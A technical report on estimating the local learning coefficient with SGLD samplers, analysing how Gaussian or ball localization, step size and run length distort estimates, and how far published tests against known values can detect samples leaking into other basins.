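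For the loss L = w⁴(w − 1)(w − 2), the ball and Gaussian versions can give very different estimates. The LLC at w* = 0 is 1/4, and the loss has a lower basin near w = 1.7. At t = 1,000, restricting w to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.25. The Gaussian version gives about −1,700 with γ = 1,000, because the samples fall in the lower basin. With γ = 1,300, the samples stay near zero and the estimate is 0.004. No value of γ gives 0.25 at this t, because any Gaussian strong enough to keep the samples near zero also reduces the quartic term's contribution to the estimate.

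Shallow or distant basins leave more room. For a quartic direction, the estimate stays within 10% of the LLC if γ is below about 0.32√t. Excluding a basin lower by Δ at distance R takes a γ above 2tΔ/R². Both are possible only if

t < 0.026 R⁴/Δ².

With Δ = 0.01, the upper limit on t is about 260 for R = 1 and 2.6 million for R = 10. Raising t past that limit, with more data or a lower temperature, makes the Gaussian version worse, while the ball version keeps improving.

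### A strict ball in high dimension

The obvious remedy is to use a ball instead of the Gaussian. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) defines the LLC with a ball and points out that one must choose its radius r. This replaces one unknown setting with another, but any small enough r gives the right limit.

The gradient is also bounded inside a ball, which removes one obstacle to the sampler's convergence. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is above 1. They cite a theorem by which the basic Langevin sampler diverges under such growth, and they suggest that convergence proofs may be possible for compact parameter spaces.

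However, a ball with many flat directions distorts the estimate in much the same way as a Gaussian. Let u be the displacement in the directions where the loss varies, and let there be f flat directions. For a given u, the flat directions can fill a ball of radius √(r² − |u|²), whose volume is proportional to

(1 − |u|²/r²)^(f/2) ≈ exp(−f|u|²/(2r²)).

Integrating over the flat directions therefore leaves a Gaussian weight on u, with strength f/r². With a million flat directions and r = 1, the ball constrains the other directions as a Gaussian with γ = 1,000,000 would. At t = 10⁴, a direction of curvature 1 would then contribute about 0.005 to the estimate instead of 0.5.

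The ball's effective strength, f/r², doesn't grow with t, so its distortion fades as t increases. To exclude a lower basin at distance R, the ball needs a radius below R, which means an effective strength of at least f/R². The Gaussian needs a strength of 2tΔ/R². If the two basins have equally many flat directions, the ball distorts less only when t is above f/(2Δ). For a million flat directions and Δ = 0.01, this threshold is 50 million.

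A box, which limits each parameter separately, has a similar problem. Suppose a lower basin differs from w* by R/√d in each of d parameters, so that its total distance is R. The box excludes it only if the half-width is below R/√d. Along a direction that mixes many parameters, a uniform distribution on such a box is close to a Gaussian of strength at least 3d/R².

### Samplers that enforce the boundary

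Projection is the simplest way to enforce a ball. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the sampler moves the parameter to the nearest point on the surface. In f flat directions, the noise of one SGLD step with step size h adds about hf to the squared distance from w*. Near the surface of a ball of radius r, projection undoes this by shrinking the displacement from w* by a fraction of about hf/(2r²). The Gaussian term shrinks it by a fraction hγ/2 at each step. A sampler that hits the surface at every step is therefore in effect using a Gaussian term with γ = f/r².

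Rejection preserves the correct distribution inside the ball. If a proposed step leaves the ball, the sampler stays put and counts its current position again. This check takes little compute, because it needs only the distance from w* and no evaluation of the loss. But the steps must be small. Most of the ball's volume lies within about r/f of the surface, and a step is likely to cross the surface unless its noise in each coordinate is at most about r/f. Each flat coordinate ranges over roughly r/√f, so a random walk needs about f steps to cross that range, or about a million steps with a million flat directions. For comparison, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps on their linear networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

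Checking the density as well would take more computation. The Metropolis correction accepts or rejects each step with a probability that removes the error from finite steps. Lau and colleagues write that this correction is usually ineffective or inefficient for samplers that use small batches. They compute the acceptance probability only as a diagnostic, on perhaps one step in twenty, and recommend a step size that keeps its average between 0.9 and 0.95. An average in that range indicates small numerical errors, but it doesn't show that the samples stayed near w*, because an accurate sampler can also leave the basin.

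### Sampling at two temperatures

Watanabe gives an estimator that doesn't require the loss at w*. It takes the average of nL_n at each of two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, and divides the difference by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂. That loss cancels, leaving λ. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) restates the result for β₁ and β₂ proportional to 1/log n, with a random error of order 1/√log n. Both works concern the whole parameter space, so the method yields the global learning coefficient unless something else localizes the samples.

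Adding a Gaussian brings back its problems. With the same γ at both temperatures, a quadratic minimum gives

½ Σ [t₁h_i/(t₁h_i + γ)] [t₂h_i/(t₂h_i + γ)].

Each term contains the damping factors for both temperatures, so the result is lower than either ordinary estimate. If γ = ct at each temperature, the result is again exactly ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + c).

The two-temperature method can also make an escape harder to notice. If the samples at both temperatures move to a lower basin with coefficient λ′, the ordinary estimate is λ′ − tΔ, which is often negative, a sign that something is wrong. The two-temperature estimate is λ′, a plausible positive number for the wrong basin. If only the colder sampler escapes, the error is large and positive, about 100 for Δ = 0.01 and t values of 5,000 and 10,000.

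### Measuring volume directly

The LLC is an exponent in a volume law, so one could estimate it by measuring volumes at several values of ε and taking the slope of log V against log ε. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate a network's local volume, meaning the probability that a random draw from a Gaussian or uniform prior lands in a region of similar behaviour around the network. The method measures how far the region extends along chosen directions. It uses importance sampling, which samples directions likely to matter more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

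In experiments, the estimated volume fell during training and was smaller for networks that overfit than for ones that generalized. The paper takes this as a sign that the estimate at least correlates with the true volume. The estimate is of the volume itself, including the constant c in front of ε^λ, rather than of the exponent λ.

Measuring along rays from w* is local in a different way from using a ball. If each ray stops where the loss excess first reaches ε, a basin behind a barrier higher than ε cannot contribute, however low its loss. The measurement may also miss part of the valley containing w*, if the valley bends so that every straight line from w* to that part crosses loss excess above ε.

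Finding the right directions is also hard when a minimum is degenerate. For K = u² + v⁴, the volume scales as ε^(3/4), but most rays have a noticeable component along u and reach only about √ε before the loss excess exceeds ε. Using only those rays, we would estimate a volume proportional to ε and an LLC of 1. The longer rays that account for the ε^(3/4) scaling lie within about ε^(1/4) radians of the v axis. In a network with thousands of quadratic and quartic directions, random rays would almost never point close enough to the long directions, and the slope would be close to d/2. So this method tends to count quartic directions as quadratic, whereas a strong Gaussian omits them.

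The same paper proposes running SGLD at a sequence of temperatures and combining the results by thermodynamic integration. According to the paper, this would be more accurate than the ray method but probably much slower, and could serve as a ground truth for it. But the sampler would still have to be kept near the network, especially at high temperatures, where the loss hardly restrains it, so one would again have to choose between a Gaussian and a wall.

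## How far the sampler travels in a neural network

An SGLD run stops after several thousand steps, often long before the samples have spread as far as the Gaussian allows. In large networks, the length of the run can matter more than γ. Calculations below without a citation are original to this report. In this section, h is a curvature and ε is the SGLD step size, not a loss threshold.

### A thin shell around w*

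Under the exact localized posterior, the standard deviation is 1/√(th + γ) along a direction of curvature h and 1/√γ along a flat direction. With t = 10⁴ and γ = 1, the samples spread by about 0.01 along a direction of curvature 1 and by 1 along a flat one. Squared displacements add up over directions, so with d flat directions the typical distance from w* is √(d/γ), which is 1,000 for a million flat directions and γ = 1.

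The distance from w* hardly varies from sample to sample. Its standard deviation is about 0.7/√γ however large d is, so nearly all the samples in this example lie between 997 and 1,003 from w*. The density is highest at w*, but there is almost no volume near it. Two independent samples are about 1,414 apart, further from each other than from w*.

Restricting samples to a ball of radius 1,000 has almost the same effect, since the ball's effective strength in any one direction is also 1. A uniform sample from the ball typically lies within 0.001 of its surface, and a sample from the Gaussian has a chance below 10⁻⁴³ of being more than 1,010 from w*. The ball and the Gaussian differ mainly for displacements along a single direction that are comparable with the radius. Samples restricted to the ball can never reach a lower basin at distance 1,100, but under the Gaussian the basin can attract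 samples if tΔ exceeds about 600,000.

In a real network, the low-loss region around w* curves and may end, and the loss then pushes the sampler back, so √(d/γ) is an upper limit on how far it travels. A run's average squared distance from w* shows how close it comes to this limit. For a quadratic loss, that average is (d − 2λ̂)/γ, by the formula MacKay used for the effective number of parameters. Published values of λ̂ are usually a tiny fraction of d, so γ times the average squared distance should be close to d. If it is far below d, either the run was too short or the directions that looked flat at w* do not stay flat.

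### The end of the run as a localizer

In a flat direction, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εγ/2 and adds noise of variance ε. After T steps from w*, the variance is

(1/γ)(1 − exp(−εγT)).

If εγT is small, the sampler's variance is about εT, which does not depend on γ. Its spread matches that of a Gaussian with precision 1/(εT). The sampler is effectively on a random walk, because the localization term needs about 2/(εγ) steps to affect it noticeably.

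The same formula holds in a curved direction with th + γ in place of γ. When γ is negligible, a quadratic direction contributes

½(1 − exp(−εthT))

to the estimate at step T. A Gaussian would give the same contribution if its strength were th/(exp(εthT) − 1). This equals 1/(εT) in a flat direction but falls almost to zero in a steep one. A short run therefore distorts the estimate less than a Gaussian that holds the flat directions equally tightly. With εT = 0.001, a direction with th = 5,000 contributes 0.497 in the run but only 0.417 under a Gaussian with γ = 1,000.

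Steep directions limit the step size. Cai calculates how much finite steps widen the spread of samples around a quadratic minimum. In the notation here, they multiply the variance by 1/(1 − εth/4). In one of Cai's tests, this raised the expected estimate from 0.5 to 0.526, and the sampler returned 0.5275.

Because of these two errors, a direction contributes within 10% of its true ½ only if th lies between about 2.3/(εT) and 0.36/ε. The upper end is about T/6 times the lower end, so 50,000 steps cover curvatures that differ by up to a factor of about 8,000, and 3,000 steps cover a factor of about 500. Changing the step size scales both ends equally, so only more steps increase this ratio. This fits the warning from Cullen and colleagues that a very small step size can freeze the sampler and give an estimate near zero.

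### The arithmetic on published settings

For linear networks of about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps and γ = 1. This makes εT = 0.001, and the Gaussian would take about 10⁸ steps to act, 2,000 times the length of the run. In flat directions, the run therefore behaves like a Gaussian with γ ≈ 1,000. Setting γ to 10 instead of 1 would have changed this effective precision by less than 1%.

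If all 10⁸ directions were flat, the samples would end up a distance of about 316 from w*, compared with 10,000 under the exact posterior. Lau and colleagues drew the weights of these networks from a standard normal distribution, so a typical weight would move by about 3% of its size instead of 100%.

Their t was about 72,000. The loss and the run length have equal influence at a curvature of 0.014, but with γ = 1 alone that point would be 0.000014. Higher-order directions are even slower. After such a run, a direction with K = u⁴ would contribute roughly half of its true 0.25, though a steeper quartic would come closer.

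One set of experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, 3,000 steps and γ = 1. The effective precision is about 1,700, and the Gaussian would need 10 million steps to take effect. In typical runs, the samples end at most about 80 from w*, compared with the 3,300 implied by γ = 1.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, used very different settings to estimate LLCs for several small models, tuning the sampler for numerical stability. The table compares five settings from Lau and colleagues with four from Lakkapragada, which are in the last four rows. The last column gives the precision in flat directions at the end of a run, γ/(1 − exp(−εγT)).

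| Model | γ | ε | Steps | Effective precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, 1,000 parameters | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 200 |
| Linear networks, 100 million parameters | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ResNet18, varying the learning rate | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| ResNet18, varying a weight penalty (with momentum) | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million parameters | 100 | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100 |
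| Modular addition network | 5 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 500 | 5 |
| Toy model of superposition | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 400 | 5.5 |
| Polynomial regression | 1 | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| Autoencoder | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 51 |

The effective precision ranges from 1.2 to 10,000, although γ is 1 in every case. The Gaussian alone determines how far the sampler spreads for the transformer and the modular addition network, and mostly determines it for polynomial regression. In the other cases, the run ends before the sampler spreads as far as the Gaussian would allow.

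The precision rises with the size of the linear networks because larger models need smaller steps to remain stable. Lau and colleagues partly compensated with longer runs. From the smallest networks to the largest, they cut the step size by a factor of 25 and increased the number of steps by a factor of 5.

Each set of ResNet18 experiments used fixed sampler settings so that its estimates would be comparable. Comparisons between sets are less safe, because the runs for the weight penalty held flat directions about six times as tightly as the runs for the learning rate did, even though γ was the same.

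### The MNIST sweep

In their 2023 work on handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient at minima found by ordinary SGD and by entropy-SGD, using γ = 10, 100 and 1,000 and runs of 100 to 1,000 steps. Longer runs raised the estimates and reduced their variance, and 100 steps appeared to be too few. A large γ had much the same effect as a short run. Estimates were lower for entropy-SGD than for ordinary SGD, and this difference was fairly robust to the choice of γ and run length.

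The variance formula explains why. The values below are the effective precision at the end of each run, assuming the step size of 10⁻⁵ from their main experiment.

| Steps | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,005 | 1,051 | 1,582 |
| 400 | 255 | 303 | 1,019 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 158 | 1,000 |

A run of 1,000 steps with γ = 1,000 keeps the sampler as close to w* along the flat directions as a run of 100 steps with γ = 10. At 100 steps, γ = 10 and γ = 100 have almost the same effect. The averages in this experiment included the first steps, when the samples were still at w*, so in the shortest runs the average variance was only about half the final variance.

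Lau and colleagues thought the estimates might be levelling off as the runs grew longer. Even if they were, the sampler may not have reached the localized posterior. For γ = 10, the Gaussian would need about 20,000 steps to take effect, twenty times as many as in their longest run.

Later, they recommended running the sampler until the recorded loss is flat and discarding the samples before that point. They warned that even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. But a flat trace is weak evidence that the run is long enough. In the earlier example, with 1,000 curvatures in every factor of ten, a tenfold longer run adds about 500 to the estimate, but the last tenth of a run adds only 23. If the estimate is already in the thousands, that slope would be hard to see. Movement along exactly flat directions does not change the loss, so the trace cannot show it.

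### Staying in a basin that the posterior would leave

A run that starts at w* can give a local estimate even when almost all of the posterior's mass is elsewhere. For the earlier loss L = w⁴(w − 1)(w − 2), with w* = 0, t = 1,000 and γ = 1, the exact posterior is concentrated in the lower basin near w = 1.73, so exact sampling would give an estimate of about −1,765. To reach that basin from zero, the sampler has to cross a barrier of height 0.099 at w = 0.77, where the density is about e⁻⁹⁹ times its value at w*. The expected wait is more than 10⁴⁰ steps at any stable step size, so in practice the run stays near zero and returns about 0.25, which is the LLC.

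Raising t shifts more of the posterior's mass to the lower basin, but it also makes the barrier harder for the sampler to cross. In this example, each increase of t by 100 multiplies the waiting time by about 20,000. Cullen and colleagues' advice to raise nβ first can therefore work at a local minimum if a barrier surrounds it and the run is not too long.

In a large network, the recorded loss can be well above the top of a barrier that the sampler can't cross. If the LLC is 1,000, the samples have an average excess loss of 1,000/t, ten times the height of a 100/t barrier. But that excess is spread over thousands of directions, with about 1/(2t) in each quadratic one. To cross, the sampler would need 100/t of excess loss in the direction of the barrier, which is very unlikely.

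Even without a barrier, a run can be too short to reach the region where most of the posterior lies. For K = x²y⁴ with w* = (0, 1), t = 10⁴ and γ = 1, the exact posterior gives an estimate close to 1/4, because most samples are near the more degenerate line y = 0. A run with εT = 0.001 moves y by only about 0.03, so it gives 0.50, the LLC of w*.

This valley is wider at smaller y, so the sampler drifts along its floor towards the line. If we ignore the weak spring, half of all runs would reach the line by εT ≈ 0.4, or about 20 million steps at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸. The estimate would then fall towards 1/4. So a longer run raises the estimate while the sampler is still spreading along slow directions, and lowers it if the sampler reaches a more degenerate region. In the MNIST sweep, the first effect was evidently larger.

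An estimate from a confined run depends on the sampler as well as on the loss, t and γ. Cai distinguishes the fluctuation of the loss along a finite path, its value under the exact localized posterior, and the learning coefficient. The fluctuation along the path approaches the posterior value only if the sampler mixes and its step-size errors vanish. The posterior value approaches the learning coefficient only if the samples stay in the intended region as t grows. In the one-dimensional example, better mixing would make the estimate a worse measure of the LLC, because the sampler would escape that region.

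### A benchmark for local sampling

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that convergence to the whole posterior is the wrong standard for neural networks. Existing convergence proofs for Langevin samplers usually assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The gradient of a deep linear network grows faster than that, so the proofs don't apply, but a sampler could still be accurate near a minimum.

They ran five samplers on randomly generated linear networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each run took 50,000 steps with γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and they discarded the first 90% of the steps. They recorded the error of each LLC estimate, how often two estimates were in the right order, and how many runs diverged.

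Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but this is weak evidence that a sampler works. Estimates tend to be too low at small step sizes and too high at large ones, so they can pass through the true value in between. A wide range of accurate step sizes is better evidence. By that measure, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adapt their step sizes, did best, although their advantage was less clear in the smallest networks. Plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged.

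Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the "effective support" of a run, the region it explores, as a central open problem. A random walk gives a partial answer for plain SGLD in flat directions, where the sampler spreads by about √(εT) per direction until the Gaussian term starts to confine it. The random walk doesn't explain how the samplers behave where valleys bend or cross.

The size of the weights also matters. Hitchcock and Hoogland initialized the weights between two layers of width 2,500 with a standard deviation of 0.02, smaller than Lau and colleagues used. A plain run with εT = 0.001 moves a weight in a flat direction by 0.03, which is more than its typical size. The same run would change the weights in Lau and colleagues' experiment by only 3%.

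### Preconditioned samplers

RMSProp-SGLD divides each parameter's step size by a running estimate of the size of its recent loss gradients, so parameters with small gradients take larger steps. If a flat parameter's gradients are a hundredth of the size that leaves the step unchanged, its step is about 100 times larger. Its effective precision falls from 1/(εT) to 1/(100εT), though the Gaussian term limits how far it can fall.

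Even when preconditioning leaves the target distribution unchanged, how local a short run is depends on how fast the sampler moves. A sampler that mixes better along flat directions depends more on γ to stay near w* and reaches more degenerate regions sooner. Replacing SGLD with RMSProp-SGLD at the same γ and run length can therefore change which region the estimate describes.

In Hitchcock and Hoogland's implementation, the step sizes depend on the loss gradient but not on the localization term. They change during the run, and the update has no correction term for this, so even an infinitely long run samples the localized posterior only approximately. The step sizes are also scaled separately for each parameter, so a flat direction that combines many parameters gets no larger steps if each of those parameters has large gradients by itself.

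Preconditioning is now common. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses it for its LLC estimates. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses RMSProp-SGLD to measure how single training examples affect a small linear network. Its reported settings are γ = 5,000, β = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. In plain SGLD with these settings, the localization term would multiply a displacement along a flat direction by −1.5 at every step, and the run would diverge. The nominal step size of an adaptive sampler is therefore a poor guide to how far it moves.

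### Choosing γ

Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, while reducing the step size and lengthening the run until the loss settles. They base this advice mostly on linear networks. In runs as short as theirs on the largest networks, any γ in that range has almost no effect on flat directions, so the run length localizes the samples instead. The same γ would matter in a much longer run or with an adaptive sampler.

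Other studies choose γ by the results it gives. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* searched values from 0.01 to 1,000,000. It kept the settings that gave roughly the known LLC of a linear network, then picked the combination whose influence measurements best matched the effect of leaving out each training example. This is a sensible way to calibrate an influence measure, but it doesn't show which γ to use when estimating LLCs in other networks.

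Cullen and colleagues conclude more modestly from their own sweep that any comparison should keep γ and the step size constant. Their estimates changed a lot with γ, which suggests that the Gaussian constrained the sampler in their runs, at least over part of the range. If the run length had been the tighter limit, changing γ would have made little difference.

There may be no localization strength that works well for large language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report that in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the sampler under standard localization moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the Gaussian strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the Gaussian.

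If a typical weight is 0.02, limiting displacements in flat directions to a tenth of that requires γ of roughly 250,000. At t = 10⁴, the Gaussian then outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below 25. If nearly all the curvatures are smaller than that, the estimate is close to t Tr(H)/(2γ) and no longer reflects the number of constrained directions.

Ji and colleagues changed several things at once. They perturbed one attention head or MLP layer at a time, which greatly reduces the number of directions in which the sampler can move. They measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights, so a single Gaussian width corresponds to the same relative change in every weight matrix. They also added an explicit boundary that keeps the samples where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Finally, they used the divergence from the trained model's own predictions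 as the loss, which makes the trained parameter an exact minimum with no lower basin elsewhere.

They also evaluated a quadratic approximation of the loss on the same samples. The difference between the average loss and the average of this approximation shows how much of an estimate doesn't come from curvature. In their experiments, when a sampler left the region where predictions stay the same, fourth-order terms made a large contribution to the estimate. Such an estimate partly measures how the loss rises far from the trained weights.

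## What tests against known values show about localization

A test against a known value can reveal leakage only if w* has a different LLC from the region the samples might stray into. If all nearby minima have the same LLC, or if the reference value is the global coefficient, a sampler that leaves the region around w* can still pass. Most published tests have one of these limitations. Calculations below without a citation are original to this report.

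### Monomial losses

Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the estimator on small models whose excess loss is the square of a monomial in the weights, such as w₁w₂. They used 1,000 data points, γ = 1 and ten repeats per estimate. For w₁w₂, where the LLC is 0.5, SGLD gave 0.29 and 0.32 in two sets of runs, and a conventional Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler gave 0.33. The estimates were also low for monomials in a single weight, at 0.41 to 0.47 instead of 0.5.

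Most of the gap for w₁w₂ comes from the multiplicity. At β = 1/log n, t is about 145, and the noise variance in the model doubles the factor multiplying w₁²w₂² to about 290. The exact formula for two crossing valleys then gives 0.37.

The noise in the training data explains the rest. The true parameter fits a finite data set slightly worse than the best-fitting parameter does, so subtracting the training loss at the true parameter makes the estimate too low. For a single weight, this lowers the expected estimate from 1/2 to (1 − β)/2, which is 0.43 here. For w₁w₂, the same effect lowers it from 0.37 to about 0.32. If each repeat used a new data set, the average of ten repeats would have a standard error of about 0.03, and all the reported values would be consistent with these predictions.

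The samplers were therefore accurate, and the low estimates come from the small sample. But the test can't detect leakage, because the local and global learning coefficients are equal at the origin. For w₁w₂, every minimum has LLC 1/2, and for any other monomial, the origin has the smallest LLC of all the minima.

Lau and colleagues also plotted sample paths at γ = 0.0001, 1 and 10,000, which give the Gaussian standard deviations of 100, 1 and 0.01. With w₁w₂ and t = 290, the exact localized posterior would give estimates of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.000003 respectively. The weakest Gaussian gives the best estimate because, for this loss, the sampler can leave w* without making the estimate worse.

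### Two minima of one loss

The same 2023 paper has a test that compares two minima of one loss with different LLCs,

K = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

The line w₁ = 1 has LLC 1/2, and the origin has LLC 1/4 because K rises there as the eighth power of the distance in two dimensions. The two test points, one on the line and one at the origin, are 1.04 apart. With γ = 0.2, 5,000 steps of size 10⁻⁴ and 500 repeats, the estimated LLC was correctly lower at the origin than at the point on the line.

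This shows that the procedure as a whole can distinguish the two minima, but the Gaussian contributed little to that. Its standard deviation at γ = 0.2 is 2.2, more than twice the distance between the points. The length of the run restricted the samples more, since 5,000 steps of this size spread them by only about 0.7 in a flat direction.

An exact sampler would not have separated the points. At t = 1,000, to leading order, about 85% of the posterior mass is near the origin whichever of the two points the Gaussian is centred on, so both estimates would be close to 0.29 and differ by less than 0.01. The rule for equally good minima requires a γ of about 3.2 at this t, sixteen times the value used.

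A barrier between the line and the origin may also have helped. The lowest path between them runs along the w₁ axis and crosses a pass of height 0.0067 at w₁ = 0.8. At t = 1,000, the density at the pass is about a thousandth of the density on the line, so few runs of this length would cross. At t = 145, it is more than a third of the density on the line, so the barrier would hardly slow the sampler.

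Raising γ wouldn't have made the ranking a good test of locality either. At γ = 100 and t = 1,000, the estimates would be about 0.48 on the line and 0.004 at the origin, where the loss is of higher order. The ranking would be correct, but the estimate at the origin would be far below the true value of 1/4. A test of locality therefore has to compare the estimates with the true values, not only with each other.

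### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks allow tests at a realistic size because their learning coefficient is known exactly. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for it in 2024, given the layer widths and the rank of the target map. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 54 networks in the largest class. They estimated the LLC at the true parameter and at parameters found by training, and the estimates were close to Aoyagi's values in both cases.

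*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) presents these experiments as the first check of the estimator's accuracy on large networks. The earlier comparisons with true values covered only two-parameter models.

The agreement with known values is good evidence that the estimator works at scale. The LLCs span several orders of magnitude, and severe damping by the Gaussian or far too short a run would have pulled the estimates well below the true values. The agreement is weak evidence about locality because, as both papers point out, Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while the experiments measure the LLC at one randomly chosen global minimum. If samples moved into a more degenerate region, the estimate would get closer to the reference value and the result would look better.

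The test also rules out leakage into a basin with lower loss. Lau and colleagues generated the training outputs from the true network without adding noise, so the training loss at the true parameter is zero, the lowest value a squared error can take.

The LLCs of a linear network's global minima can differ considerably. Both papers state that they should be close to one another, but only as an expectation. Take a network with two weight matrices, A and B, in which every layer has the same even width h and the target map is zero. Aoyagi's formula gives a global learning coefficient of 3h²/8. At a minimum where A is invertible and B is zero, small changes in B can produce any small change in the product AB, so all h² of its entries count toward the LLC, which is h²/2. For h = 100, the global coefficient is 3,750 and the local one is 5,000.

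The gap is smaller for targets of higher rank. If the target has rank 50 and only one of the two matrices has reduced rank, the reference value is 4,688 and a correct local estimate would be 5,000, which is 7% higher. That difference is hard to see on a plot spanning several orders of magnitude, but it could be tested, because many of the random networks in these experiments have reduced-rank matrices.

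Hitchcock and Hoogland say that Aoyagi's formula gives the LLC at the parameter they sample from, but these examples show that this is not true in general. Their relative errors therefore combine the sampler's error with the difference between the local and global coefficients. This probably doesn't change their ranking of samplers by the range of usable step sizes, but even when the average error is exactly zero, the estimates could be slightly below the local value on average. Their measure of how often two estimates are in the right order doesn't test locality either, because each pair comes from two different networks.

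### The other experiments in the follow-up paper

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a Metropolis-corrected Langevin sampler that uses the full data set, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. With data sets of 100 to 100,000 points, the two methods gave almost identical estimates, so small batches evidently had little effect on the estimates here. SGLD was much faster on the large data sets. However, the true LLC of this network is unknown, and two methods that sample from the same localized posterior would agree even if that posterior were centred on the wrong region.

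Another of their experiments is closer to a test of locality because it follows one network through a single loss landscape. When a deep linear network starts from very small weights, training passes near a series of saddle points at which the network computes maps of increasing rank. A modified version of the estimate rose each time the training loss fell. So the estimate can distinguish points in the same landscape, even when regions of lower loss exist. But the experiment can't check the estimate's values, because a saddle has lower-loss parameters arbitrarily close to it, so the LLC as defined for a minimum doesn't exist there.

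In the rescaling test for ReLU networks, as described in the paper, the preconditioner multiplies both the gradient and the noise variance, which leaves the target distribution unchanged. But with this update, the test is easy to pass when the Gaussian's spring term is negligible, because a run in the rescaled network is then exactly the rescaled version of a run in the original network, and both visit the same losses.

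### Exact values for two-parameter losses

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact LLC at the origin for any polynomial loss excess in two variables with rational coefficients. The algorithm tries to find the LLC from the Newton polygon, a region in the plane whose boundary depends on which powers of the two variables appear in the polynomial. If the polygon doesn't give the answer directly, the algorithm changes coordinates and tries again. The number of changes is bounded, so the algorithm always stops.

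They applied it to networks with two parameters, in which every layer repeats the same 2 × 2 weight matrix and the activation raises its input to a fixed power. When the activation squares its input, the LLC falls from 3/4 for one layer to 3/124 for five. They then ran SGLD at γ = 1 with five chains, each taking 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵.

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
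| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, including those for the higher powers they tried. They used the same sampler settings throughout and note that the estimator is known to be sensitive to them.

The length of the run can explain why the error grows with depth. The output of the five-layer network contains products of up to 31 weights, so in most directions the loss rises with the 62nd power of the distance from the origin. At t = 10⁴, such a loss reaches 1/t at a distance of about 0.86, but the run spreads the samples by only about 0.3, where the loss is still almost zero. For one layer, the corresponding distances are about 0.01 and 0.1, which the samples easily reach.

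These results are a useful warning about very degenerate minima, but they don't test for leakage. The origin is at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss, so the sampler couldn't lower the estimate below the LLC by straying to one of those points.

The algorithm could supply the values for a test that does. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues explain how to find the LLC at other minima of the same loss. They factor the polynomial and group the factors by power. At an ordinary point on the curve where a factor of power k vanishes, the LLC is 1/k, which matches the values found earlier for the two lines of x²y⁴. For each of the finitely many remaining points, such as crossings, they move the point to the origin and run the algorithm. If the point has irrational coordinates, the algorithm needs an extension that they leave to future work. A tester could generate many such losses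 and choose pairs of minima that have different LLCs and are a known distance apart.

### A sweep of the Gaussian's width

Cai varied the width of the Gaussian on the loss u²v², whose LLC is known. Each run used t = 10⁴ and 100,000 steps, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.05 to 50 (γ from 400 down to 0.0004). The second column of the table gives the usual estimate, computed with the exact minimum loss. The third gives the variance-based estimate, corrected for evaluation noise.

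| Standard deviation | Average-based estimate | Variance-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The values at the top are large because Cai centred the Gaussian on (0.2, 0.2), which isn't a minimum. tK is 16 there, so a tight Gaussian holds the samples where the loss is well above its lowest value. As the Gaussian widens, the samples can reach the valleys and the estimate falls.

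Both estimates barely change once the standard deviation reaches 1. Cai treats this as a useful sign of stability for this sampler, but not as proof that the width doesn't matter, since the exact average still depends on it logarithmically. The estimates level off there because the run ends before the samples can spread much further. Each step adds noise of variance 10⁻⁵ in each coordinate, so 100,000 steps spread the samples by about 1 in a flat direction. With exact sampling and a Gaussian centred on the crossing, the estimate would rise from 0.41 at a standard deviation of 1 to 0.46 at 50, which is less than the variation of about 0.06 between the five trials.

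A user who widened the Gaussian until the estimate stopped changing might conclude that it no longer depended on localization, when it had come to depend on the run length instead. Because every minimum of u²v² has LLC 1/2, this sweep couldn't have detected leakage at any width. Cullen and colleagues varied γ on a trained network, but nobody knows that network's LLC. None of these experiments varies γ at two minima of the same loss that have different, known LLCs.

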